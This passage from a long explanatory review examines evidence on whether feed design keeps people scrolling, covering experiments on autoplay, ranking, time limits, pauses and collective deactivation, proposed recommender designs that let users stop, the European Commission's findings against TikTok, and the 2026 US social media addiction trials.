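The 21-minute figure is less certain than it looks. Daily viewing went up in both groups, perhaps because being in a study made people think about Netflix, but it went up less in the group without autoplay. The researchers judged whether the difference was due to chance from how much each group's average had varied over the previous six months, before the study could affect anyone's viewing. With 38 people in each group, a few who reacted to the study by watching far more could have shifted the result.

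Some of the lost minutes may also have been time when no one was watching. Netflix's records show only what played, and several participants said they used Netflix to fall asleep. With autoplay on, the records may show three episodes for a person who fell asleep during the first.

About half of the people who had turned autoplay off planned to turn it back on, mostly because it was convenient, and about a third planned to leave it off. This suggests that autoplay had not made everyone watch episodes they regretted, since more of them would then presumably have wanted to leave it off. The third who planned to leave it off probably didn't value the extra episodes much.

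### Endless scrolling, notifications and pauses

None of these experiments tested endless scrolling by itself. TipTop's users could still scroll endlessly when their posts became random, so Kalra's result is about ranking. The Netflix study lists infinite scroll as a feature to measure next. A clean test would keep the same posts in the same order but add a page break after every twenty, say, with a button to load more. The Netflix result suggests this would have some effect, but it may be smaller, because people watching short videos already have to swipe for each new one, while Netflix viewers can keep watching without doing anything.

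Notifications bring people back to an app they have closed. *Addictive Platform Features and Digital Addiction* (Harpenau, Taş and Wiewiorra, 2025) summarises two experiments on them. In the first, by Fitz and colleagues (2019), people who received their phone notifications in batches felt more attentive, productive and in control of their phones. People who received no notifications gained less and worried more about missing out. In the second, by Dekker and colleagues (2025), turning notifications off did not change how people used their phones.

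The second result makes sense if other cues, such as waiting for a lift, already prompt most checks. People without notifications may also have checked more often to see what they had missed, making up for the visits that notifications would have prompted. The first experiment's result was about how people felt, which can improve even if their hours of use stay the same.

A forced pause before an app opens would affect habitual checks that a change in ranking can't, because ranking has no effect until the person is looking at the feed. *Paper Skygest* (2026), which describes a feed of academic papers on the social network Bluesky, suggests that researchers could use entertainment feeds there to test a delay or a wellness reminder, an idea it takes from Grüning and colleagues. Such a test would have to measure how many minutes people spend as well as how often they turn back. If someone turns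 back five times a day but stays twice as long on the sixth attempt, counting only the times they turned back would overstate how much time the pause saved.

### What users say about these features

In late 2025, Harpenau and colleagues asked 3,252 people in Germany about six features, including endless scrolling or autoplay, personalised content and notifications. Each person answered about social networks, video platforms or online shops. For most combinations of feature and service, a majority said the feature had no effect on how long they used the service. Endless scrolling or autoplay averaged 3.27 on a scale from 1 (much less use) to 5 (much more use), where 3 meant no effect, and personalised content had the same average.

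The averages hide large differences. Of the people who answered about endless scrolling on social networks, 40% said it made them use the service more often or for longer. Other people said some features made them use a service less, which is plausible if they find those features annoying.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the experiments. People can't observe the evening they would have had without autoplay, so they have to guess at its effect and may overestimate or underestimate it. Before the Netflix experiment, 95% of participants felt in control of how long they spent on Netflix. They may have been right, in the sense that they could have stopped whenever they decided to, but autoplay could still have changed how often they made that decision.

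Many people also don't notice the features. Only 48% of the Germans who answered about video platforms said that one they used had autoplay, and only 58% of those who answered about social networks reported endless scrolling. Some had turned a feature off, but probably not enough to explain the low figures. Harpenau and colleagues asked about a feature's effect only if the person had reported having it, so the survey misses people who were influenced by a feature without noticing it.

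Most of the effects in the ranking experiments are too small for even an attentive user to notice. Nobody could tell that a change in ranking had cut their time on Facebook by 22 seconds that day, and it is reasonable to say the change had no effect on that person. Across a billion users, though, 22 seconds each would come to about six million hours a day.

The survey also found that people who said the features prolonged their use scored higher on an addiction questionnaire. On social networks, 25% of them were above the threshold for being at risk, compared with 15% of everyone else. The features might have caused the higher scores. But people who already worry about scrolling too much are also more likely to have looked for something to blame, so the same pattern could appear even if the features had no effect. An experiment could separate these explanations by removing the features for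 some of the worried people and seeing whether their symptoms improve.

### What the lost minutes were worth

If people spend less time on a feed after its ranking is removed, the ranking had been increasing their use. This doesn't show that the extra minutes were compulsive, or even that people regretted them, because replacing either a good recommender or a manipulative one with random posts would reduce use.

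According to Harpenau and colleagues, Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter (2025) had people switch to a less personalised TikTok feed. Participants opened the app less often, spent less time on it and regulated their use better, but they also enjoyed it less. The improvement in self-regulation suggests that some of the time they cut had conflicted with their own goals. But a duller feed is also easier to put down, so using it less doesn't necessarily mean that they gained self-control.

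To find out whether the lost minutes were compulsive, researchers would need to ask people beforehand how long they wanted to spend, then see whether changing the feed brought their use closer to that. If someone who planned on 30 minutes watches for 70 with ranking and 35 without it, ranking was probably causing a self-control problem. If they had planned on 70, the same 35-minute drop just leaves them worse off.

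Total time also can't show whether ranking kept people's interest from fading over an evening, or made the feed more appealing throughout while their interest faded at the usual rate. To distinguish these, researchers would have to compare how interest changes between the first and last ten minutes of a session under each kind of feed.

People who spend less time on one app may also spend more on another. In a follow-up survey of over 8,000 TipTop users, those whose use had fallen most reported spending more time on other platforms. The 35% fall therefore overstates how much less they scrolled altogether. It may also be a poor guide to what would happen if every platform dropped ranking, because people would have no ranked feed to move to. They might stay on TipTop for longer than they did in the experiment and still spend less time on feeds overall. Moving to another app doesn't show whether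 someone's use was compulsive, because a person who can't stop scrolling would do it, and so would a person who likes cricket videos and no longer gets any.

A short experiment can also overstate or understate the effect of a new feed. People may react strongly at first and then get used to it, or they may keep using it out of habit for weeks before they drift away. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust. Their experiment lasted long enough for that, but the Netflix one did not. If the ranking changed for everybody, the people who make the videos would probably make different ones, and even a long experiment on a small share of users does not capture that.

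Researchers also depend on companies for the best data. Kalra could follow every post that people viewed because TipTop cooperated, and the agreement put no limits on publishing the results as long as the company stayed anonymous. Gauthier and colleagues worked without X's help, so the company couldn't influence the study, but they had to rely on what people said about their own use. Stray and colleagues measured time themselves, but only in desktop browsers, so a person who closed Facebook on a laptop and opened it on a phone would have looked like someone who had stopped. The Netflix researchers got complete viewing records without the company's cooperation by having participants request their own data, which privacy laws in Europe and California entitle users to do. That worked for 76 people who were each paid $35, but it would be much harder with the number of participants needed to find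 a small group of compulsive users.

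## How far do users' own choices and circumstances limit use?

Economists try to tell a self-control problem from a strong preference by asking people about their viewing tomorrow evening. Someone who watches videos for two hours a night because she loves them will predict two hours and has no reason to want a limit. Someone who knows he has a self-control problem may pay for a limit. If he doesn't know, he will predict one hour and watch for two.

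### Payments and limits

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this on 1,933 American adults between March and July 2020. They recruited people through adverts on Facebook and Instagram that didn't mention phones or social media, and had them install an Android app that recorded every five seconds which app was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

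A random quarter of participants learned that, during a three-week period starting three weeks later, they could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use of these apps. While the payments lasted, they used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the other participants. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This lasting effect is what economists call habit formation, which Xu and colleagues couldn't establish from viewing records.

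A rational consumer in Becker and Murphy's model would have started cutting down before the payments began, since a weaker habit makes the money easier to earn. Participants' early reduction was only about 12% of what the model predicts, although they forecast the lasting effect of the payments fairly accurately.

The researchers also gave a random 60% of participants a tool for setting a daily limit on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, so people had to choose it before the temptation arose. When the time ran out, the app closed. A fifth of the group could override the limit at once, a fifth couldn't override it at all, and the rest could override it after waiting 2, 5 or 20 minutes.

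The tool was optional, but 89% of people set limits tight enough to restrict their use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. About half of the saved time went to other apps on the same phone. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, though 42% would give up nothing.

Participants without payments or limits underestimated their future use by about 6 minutes a day, or 4%, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent average and offered a reward for accuracy. People therefore knew about most of the problem.

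### From 24 minutes to 31%

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they measured, about twice the effect of the limits. To make this estimate, they first express the strength of temptation in dollars per hour. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes a day, so each dollar per hour cuts it by about 22 minutes. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes, as much as a charge of $1.09 an hour would have. The researchers take $1.09 an hour as the strength of temptation, assuming that the limits remove it completely.

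Habit then enlarges the effect. Each minute that people cut during the payment period led to 0.34 minutes less use in the following three weeks (19.2 divided by 55.9). In the three weeks after that, use was 12.3 minutes lower. About 6.6 of those minutes came from the 19.2-minute reduction just before, and the other 5.7 were a delayed effect of the payment period itself, or 0.10 for each minute cut during it. The delayed effects shrink by the same proportion each time, so they add up to 0.49 minutes for each minute cut (0.34 + 0.10 + 0.03 and so on).

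Those 0.49 minutes affect later use in turn, so if someone permanently stops watching one unwanted minute a day, their daily use eventually falls by 1 + 0.49 + 0.49² + …, or 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives 48 minutes, which is 31% of 153.

The experiment directly measured only the first 24 minutes, and its later results give some reason to doubt the rest. The effect of the limits shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week, although these numbers imply that it should have grown to about 41 minutes a day by the last three weeks as people's habits weakened. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost the motivation to keep up their limits, or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments. If habits do respond differently, the true share may be closer to 16% than to 31%.

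Other considerations suggest a higher figure. Most people could override their limits, so some temptation probably remained. Most of the paper's alternative calculations give larger effects, and reweighting the sample to resemble American adults also raises the estimate. But the surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and a tool without that guidance would probably have reduced use less.

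The 31% is also an imprecise figure for feeds. It includes web browsers, the second most used of the six apps, which people use for much besides social media, and it excludes TikTok. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) repeats the estimate but notes that short videos have become far more popular since the experiment.

For most participants, the problem looks milder than compulsion, since they gave up more than a third of their use for $2.50 an hour. The researchers estimate that overuse costs each person about 22 cents a day. They multiply 24.3 minutes of unwanted use by $1.09 an hour, then halve the result because the first unwanted minute is almost worth watching and only the last costs the full rate. This estimate is an average and leaves out any harm that builds up over months. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for about a quarter of participants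 but more than 100 minutes for 13%, and compulsive users are more likely to be in the second group.

### Reminders that people can ignore

Before the experiment, only 5% of the people who signed up used an app to limit their phone use, so being offered the tool by researchers probably contributed a lot to the high take-up of limits. Companies have had much less success with tools that teenagers have to find themselves or can dismiss.

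In 2021, Instagram introduced Take a Break, which reminds users to pause after a set time. Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports that at one point only 1.8% of teenagers used it, according to an internal document shown in court. Instagram had told the public that more than 90% of those who set the reminders kept them on, but 90% of 1.8% is about one teenager in sixty. SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool* reports that use of Quiet Mode, which silences notifications late at night, reached 8.7%. A former Instagram data scientist testified that turning such features on by default would have noticeably reduced engagement. Instagram turned Take a Break on by default for teenagers in 2024, though they can still swipe the reminder away.

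When TikTok tested a prompt that appears by default after 60 minutes of use in a day, teenagers' average use fell from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, according to court documents described in *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024). The documents come from a lawsuit by Kentucky, which had failed to redact them properly. According to the lawsuit, TikTok also planned to "revisit the design" if the tool cut teenagers' use by more than 10% (ABC News, *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*). TikTok says the complaint uses misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context.

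The limits in Allcott's experiment reduced use by about 15 times as many minutes as TikTok's prompt to teenagers. Those limits closed the app, and the adults who used them had chosen them. TikTok's result doesn't show that the teenagers couldn't stop, since some may have kept watching because they enjoyed the videos.

*Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* reports that a brief pause and decision point before an app opened cut adolescents' daily use by more than a third, while asking them to reflect on their use had no significant effect. Those given the pause tried to open the apps less often and gave up more of the attempts they made. Their remaining sessions were longer, but not by enough to cancel the reduction. This suggests that much of the use that was cut came from habitual checks that weren't worth even a short wait.

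### What else there is to do

How much a person gives up by scrolling depends on the situation. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) points out that someone waiting for a bus has little better to do. The paper also cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of social media sessions conflict with another important goal. That share probably overstates how often self-control fails, since a student can reasonably take a ten-minute break from an essay.

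The pandemic changed nearly everyone's alternatives to phone use. In Allcott's sample, 78% said it had given them more free time and 88% said it had increased their phone use. Yet they wanted to cut about the same share of their phone use as they recalled wanting to cut in 2019. A lack of alternatives can apparently raise use without making people feel much less in control. Rats similarly took more cocaine when sweet water required too much work.

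Loneliness is harder to classify because it could be a cause of heavy use or a result. *No More FOMO* (Hunt and colleagues, 2018), which Allcott and colleagues cite, reports that limiting social media reduced loneliness and depression, which is evidence that use affects loneliness. To find out how far loneliness drives use, researchers would have to change how much company people have without changing their access to their phones, as experimenters have done with rats and their access to drugs. Boredom raises the same problem, since bored people swipe more and swiping can make them more bored.

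In Allcott's experiment, payments and limits had similar effects on participants under 30 and on the whole sample, but the study included nobody under 18. According to Allyn and colleagues, a TikTok employee remarked in an internal document that minors lack the "executive function to control their screen time" and that young adults have it. The remark is not a measurement, but if it is right, tools that rely on people limiting themselves will help adults more than children. Under a settlement that Meta reached with 48 US states in August 2026, teenagers would have a daily limit of two hours that only a parent could lift. The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported it in *You only get like two hours of alcohol*.

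### Leaving alone

Researchers have also paid people to leave a platform altogether. The largest such experiment took place before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, according to Reason (2025). More than a quarter deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the rest for only the first week. On an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, the longer break improved people's scores by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. An improvement of 0.06 would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile.

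The magazine Reason concludes that the study found little evidence of harm. Northeastern University, where one of the researchers works, calls the improvement modest but meaningful. The improvement was larger for Facebook users over 35, and on Instagram it was clearest among women aged 18 to 24.

People may have felt only slightly better because of how they used the freed time. Northeastern reports that those who left Facebook spent only about nine more minutes a day offline, and that those who left Instagram moved all of the freed time to other apps. The experiment therefore mostly compared one set of apps with another, and it provides little evidence about the effect of replacing scrolling with time among friends.

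Payments in Allcott's experiment reduced use of all six apps and had no detectable effect on use of other apps. The payments also improved wellbeing by 0.09 standard deviations over three weeks, mainly because people could concentrate better. Happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, raises a more basic objection. These experiments test what happens when one person quits and their friends stay, but critics of social media are concerned with what happened when nearly all teenagers joined. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may miss the party invitations her friends still post there, so the experiment could find no benefit even if they would all be happier without it.

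### The collective trap

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, measured this difference with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked how much money students would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, first on their own and then after the researchers had asked the other participants at their university to deactivate too. Finally, they asked how much students would value having all the participants deactivate together. The table shows average answers from current users.

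| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving while the others stay | Would need $55 | Would need $47 |
| Leaving when the others have also been asked to | Would need $39 | Would need $37 |
| Having everyone leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user valued access to TikTok but would have paid to have it removed from campus, a situation the researchers call a product market trap. If this user's wellbeing is set at zero when nobody has TikTok, it is −$24 when everyone has it and −$79 when the user alone leaves, a further loss of $55. Staying is therefore the sensible choice while everyone else uses TikTok.

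A student could wish that nobody used TikTok even if its rewards satiated her and she had no trouble with self-control. She could tire of it after ten minutes and close it exactly when she had planned to, so a personal time limit would not help her. Someone with a self-control problem might want the limit whatever other people did. A lack of self-control also cannot explain why students' answers changed so much between leaving alone and leaving together, because either would remove the temptation equally well.

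In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) asked users who wished the platform didn't exist why they kept using it. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. A smaller share mentioned addiction.

The dollar figures are less certain than the general pattern. The researchers said they would carry out the collective deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students, and Instagram respondents put the chance of this at about 45%. Only around half of the people who began the surveys agreed to take part in a deactivation study. The answers about TikTok are also somewhat inconsistent, since 60% of its users would have paid for a collective break but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. Perhaps many of them wanted a month off with their friends but didn't want TikTok to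 disappear.

Some students may also have been expressing a dislike of technology companies. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps and found that people wanted to keep them, even when the alternative was for everyone to lose access. But map apps are not widely disliked, so a better comparison would be an unpopular product that people use alone.

The trap and self-control problems can reinforce each other. If one student scrolls more than he means to, he posts and replies more, so his friends would miss more by leaving. Allcott and colleagues note that their 31% estimate excludes this effect. The effect may be weaker on feeds that consist mostly of strangers' videos, and students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok when they expected others on campus to leave.

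However, leaving together may not get people off their phones. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) describes a challenge in which more than 800 University of Chicago students limited TikTok and Instagram to an hour a day for two weeks. For every ten minutes they cut, their use of other social apps rose by 8.6 minutes. In earlier experiments where people left alone, the increase was 0.9 to 4.1 minutes. The challenge had no control group, so something else may have contributed to the increase. But friends who give up an app together still want to keep in touch, and they can all move to another.

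## Can a feed be built that lets people stop?

An engagement-ranked feed always has a next item because its formula compares videos only with one another, not with the option of stopping. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such a feed end, but they have tested most of them only on simulated users. Regulators and courts are deciding what to require of real feeds.

### Breaks that the recommender schedules

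*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) proposes that a recommender learn when each user needs a break, instead of relying on users to set reminders. It borrows equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Foxes multiply while rabbits are plentiful, then eat too many of them and starve, which lets the rabbits recover. In the model, use of the feed corresponds to the foxes and the user's interest to the rabbits. Good recommendations bring the user back more often, but use wears down interest, and use later collapses too.

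In simplified notation, let x be how often the user asks for an item and z their interest, between 0 and 1. If the system answers a share p of requests with a break suggestion, then

change in x = b(1 − p)zx − ax

change in z = gz(1 − z) − d(1 − p)zx

where b is the pull of the recommendations, a is the rate at which use fades by itself, g is how fast interest recovers, and d is how much each item wears it down. A break gives the user nothing to come back for, so use falls, but it also gives interest time to recover.

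Without further changes, both quantities settle at steady levels:

z = a / (b(1 − p))

x = (g/d)(1 − z) / (1 − p)

Suppose the pull is four times the fade and g/d is 100 requests a day.

| Requests answered with a break | Interest | Requests per day | Videos shown per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.25 | 75 | 75 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 89 | 67 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 100 | 50 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 94 | 38 |
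| 75% | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

The user makes the most requests when the feed answers half of them with a break. At 75%, the user gets so little from the feed that they leave for good. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that the share of breaks that maximizes requests is 1 − 2a/b, or zero if that is negative. Breaks therefore increase requests only for users whose interest would otherwise settle below half its maximum.

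Saig and Rosenfeld define engagement as the number of interactions, and their equations count requests that bring only a break. The number of videos shown falls as p increases. At the setting that maximizes engagement, the user in the example asks for videos a third more often but sees a third fewer. That might suit someone who wants shorter sessions, but not someone trying to pick up the phone less.

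In the model, if watching never wore down a user's interest (d = 0), so that the reward never satiated, breaks could only slow the growth of use. A system that maximised engagement would therefore not suggest breaks to such users, even though they would need them most.

Saig and Rosenfeld tested learned breaks on simulated users built from MovieLens film ratings. The users' behavior followed a step-by-step version of the equations. Learned breaks raised long-run engagement by 5.98%. They also did 5.74% better than a much simpler rule that suggested a break whenever use passed a fixed threshold, even when the best threshold was chosen in hindsight. With a slightly lower threshold, the simple rule reduced engagement. The simulated users always took the break, whereas real teenagers could dismiss TikTok's 60-minute prompt and barely cut their use.

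### Counting returns instead of minutes

A company could instead leave the session alone and change what the recommender is rewarded for. Anwar and colleagues cite work by Agarwal and colleagues (2024) that uses the probability that a user returns as a sign of long-term satisfaction. Suppose one feed keeps users for 90 minutes and 70% return the next day, while another keeps them for 30 minutes and 80% return. Scoring the feeds by returns rather than session minutes would favour the second. The extra hour would add nothing to the score, so the system would no longer gain by delaying the user's exit.

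This removes a reason to keep people on the feed but doesn't add a stopping cue. The hesitation tests on a Chinese video platform showed that a recommender can increase return visits among real users, but did not show that those users were glad they came back.

Habit is the main difficulty. Suppose a good evening on the app raises an occasional user's chance of returning from 50% to 80%, but only from 97% to 98% for someone who opens the app whenever they wait for a lift. A return is then some evidence that the occasional user was satisfied, but almost none that the habitual user was. If the company simply counts returns, the habitual user looks happier, and anything that strengthens the habit, such as a well-timed notification, looks like an improvement. The students who wished TikTok didn't exist also kept returning, many of them for fear of missing out.

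A better measure might be whether people return when doing so takes some deliberate effort. For example, a company could look at whether people reinstall the app on a new phone, or how often they open it after turning notifications off. Even these returns would not prove satisfaction, because friends could still draw people back.

### Asking people what they want

Other proposals involve asking users directly what they want. According to Anwar and colleagues, Milli and colleagues tested this on Twitter and found that users were more satisfied and had fewer negative emotions when political tweets were chosen by stated preference rather than by engagement. In other work, Milli and colleagues use deliberate signals, such as clicks on a "show me less of this" button, to work out how much other behaviour reveals about what people value. Cunningham and colleagues propose short surveys about individual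 items, along with a measure of how varied a person's engagement is.

A user's ratings can reverse the ranking implied by their choices. The tired user in the earlier example gave enrichment a weight of 0.3 when choosing, and so picked the prank clip. If the same user gives it a weight of 0.7 when rating the videos later, the prank clip falls from first to last, with a score of 4.1, behind the history episode at 6.4 and the documentary at 6.2. Temptation still affects the ratings a little, so the history episode scores higher than the more enriching documentary.

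A feed of highly rated videos can still go on for ever. Anwar and colleagues' method can end a session because it compares each recommendation with what the user would otherwise do. Suppose the user has watched the history episode, and only the prank clip and the documentary are left. Going to bed has an enrichment of 6. The clip has an enrichment of only 2 but would keep the user up, while the documentary isn't tempting enough to do so. The system should therefore offer the documentary or nothing, and the user goes to bed either way. Anwar and colleagues similarly advise a platform to recommend something minimally tempting, or nothing, to a student who is putting off exam revision.

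To let people stop, the platform has to know what else they could be doing, and it can't tell from viewing records that someone has an exam tomorrow. It would be simpler to ask people at the start of the evening what time they want to stop. Most people in Allcott's experiment were willing to set limits in advance, although researchers guided them through it. The method for building such a feed has been tested only in simulations and on old film ratings, so nobody knows whether real users would accept a feed that runs out.

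### Does variety help people stop?

Xu and colleagues recommend diversity as a remedy for addiction to short videos. They used their fitted addiction curve to train a language model to imitate viewers by predicting how long a person would watch a video, based on the last few they had seen. They then reordered the videos in real sessions to balance the categories and move less popular videos up, and had the model predict viewing times for the new order. In these predictions, the curve peaked at about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and their measure of addiction went from positive to negative.

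This conflicts with the evidence that variety delays satiation and so helps keep people on a feed longer. The paper concludes that similar videos prolong engagement, but in its discussion it calls similarity "a primary driver of user fatigue".

The simulation can't settle the question. Each session kept the same number of videos, so the simulated viewer couldn't leave early or stay for more. The new order also promoted less popular videos, which people might watch for less time simply because they are worse. The model predicted viewing times fairly well for the order people had seen, but Xu and colleagues did not show the reordered feeds to anyone.

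The two results may concern different kinds of variety. In the rebounding-bandits model, a user who likes five kinds of video equally gets a reward of about 0.98 per video when the feed rotates them. If the user likes only two of the five and the others have a base reward of 0.3, the same rotation yields about 0.56, less than the 0.83 from alternating between the two favourites. Variety would therefore make the feed harder to leave when it stays within a person's tastes, but easier to leave when it ignores them, because the feed would be worse.

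Studies of real viewers have also had mixed results. In the WatchLens study, people watched for longer when recommendations were similar, but on Kuaishou, spreading similar videos out increased viewing among users who had already seen many.

To decide between these accounts, researchers would have to randomly assign people to feeds with few or many categories, keep the videos equally appealing to each person, and ask beforehand how long people wanted to watch. If variety mainly postpones satiation, people with the varied feed should exceed their planned time by more, and the gap between the groups should widen late in the session as the other group tires. If Xu and colleagues are right, people with the varied feed should stop closer to their planned time.

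TikTok kept about 10% of users in a control group without design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, according to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and cited in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). One of these users, Chase Nasca, had been watching one video after another about sadness and suicide before he died by suicide at 16, in February 2022. His death can't show what the changes would have done for him. Comparing the two groups could show how the changes affected repetition and viewing time on average, but not whether people stopped when they wanted to.

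### What the European Commission asked of TikTok

The European Commission's two sets of findings on TikTok's design call for different remedies. In February 2026, the Commission said that TikTok needed to change the basic design of its service, for example by disabling infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting its recommender. It considered the existing time limits too easy to dismiss and noted that parental controls require time and skill from parents. These demands mostly concern how a session ends. The evidence for pauses is fairly good, but no experiment has isolated the effect of infinite scroll.

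The November findings are about what the feed shows. Martin reports that, according to officials, this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The regulators analysed around 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, on themes such as "what I eat in a day", because they were concerned about the effect of seeing hundreds of them. They found that TikTok's attempts to vary the feed, which it calls "dispersion", don't work, that refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. The regulators keep their test methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming the tests, so outside researchers can't check them.

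The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want instead of how long they watch. Removing viewing time would change the ranking. In the earlier example, the bicycle video beat the dog clip 5.10 to 3.35, but it would lose 1.10 to 1.55 without the points for viewing time. However, the feed would still offer a next video, and it would still rank videos by engagement, such as likes and plays. It might even favour short, instantly appealing clips over longer videos that people value more. Using explicit preferences is therefore more important than removing viewing time, but it would help people stop only if they could also tell the feed when they had seen enough.

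According to Chan, TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. But TikTok concedes part of the Commission's case in its own risk report. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, finds that the company accepts there that recommendations may narrow what people see, that repeated viewing may harm wellbeing even when every video is within the rules, and that recommenders may contribute to extended use. TikTok rated the overall risk from engagement as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

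Isola objects that TikTok's evidence for this improvement is the removal of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion works on videos that TikTok permits, so removals can't show whether a user still gets a fifth video on the same theme. The report also doesn't specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates, and it measures user tools by how many people adopt them instead of by what they achieve.

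Both sets of findings are preliminary. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and take effective measures against them, and the Commission has yet to decide whether TikTok broke those rules. TikTok can examine the evidence and respond. A final decision against it could bring a fine of up to 6% of its global annual revenue. The decision may take a while; Isola told Stokel-Walker in February that the process had lasted a year or more in earlier cases.

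New laws may go further. Martin reports that the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. According to Isola, the forthcoming Digital Fairness Act may require companies to let consumers switch off features such as autoplay and infinite scroll. Few teenagers used Instagram's reminders, so an optional switch would probably do little by itself.

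Mbioh criticises the law for blaming interfaces and neglecting users' circumstances. There is good evidence that circumstances matter, because people used their phones more when the pandemic took away their alternatives, and many students stay on TikTok because others do. But the interface matters too. Netflix viewers watched less without autoplay, although nothing else in their lives had changed. A regulator can also change an app more easily than it can relieve loneliness. Companies can use Mbioh's argument to avoid responsibility. In its risk report, TikTok attributes harm among adults partly to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform".

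### The American trials

In the United States, people who say these designs harmed them have sued the companies. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) reports that the first verdict in the Los Angeles cases came on 25 March 2026, a day after a verdict in New Mexico that campaigners also welcomed. The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old known in court as KGM or Kaley, said she had been addicted to social media since childhood and that this had worsened her mental health problems. According to AP (2026), the jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in causing her harm. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment.

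In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta appealed in July and YouTube said it would too, so the outcome could still change.

The jury had to decide whether the companies had been negligent and whether that had contributed substantially to one woman's harm. It could do so without deciding whether a feed's reward satiates, whether her use fits a scientific definition of addiction, how many other users are in her position, or how much of the harm came from ranking rather than from endless scrolling, notifications or other people's posts. Nobody could observe how Kaley would have grown up without Instagram and YouTube. Experiments get around this problem by comparing large groups, but they measure average effects, which may differ from the effect on someone like her.

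Meta's reply has a similar weakness. The company says that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app", but Instagram can be a substantial factor without being the only one. The finding that it contributed to Kaley's harm is compatible with many other causes, and with the small average effects in experiments where people gave up the app.

Later cases have added little evidence. In July, a teenager in Florida dropped his case against Meta days before the trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled with him (Constantin, 2026, *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*). The next Los Angeles trial was due to cover claims that features such as endless scrolling had kept the plaintiffs hooked (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Meta settled on 30 October during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant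 (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so a settlement is not reliable evidence of whether its feed caused the harm.
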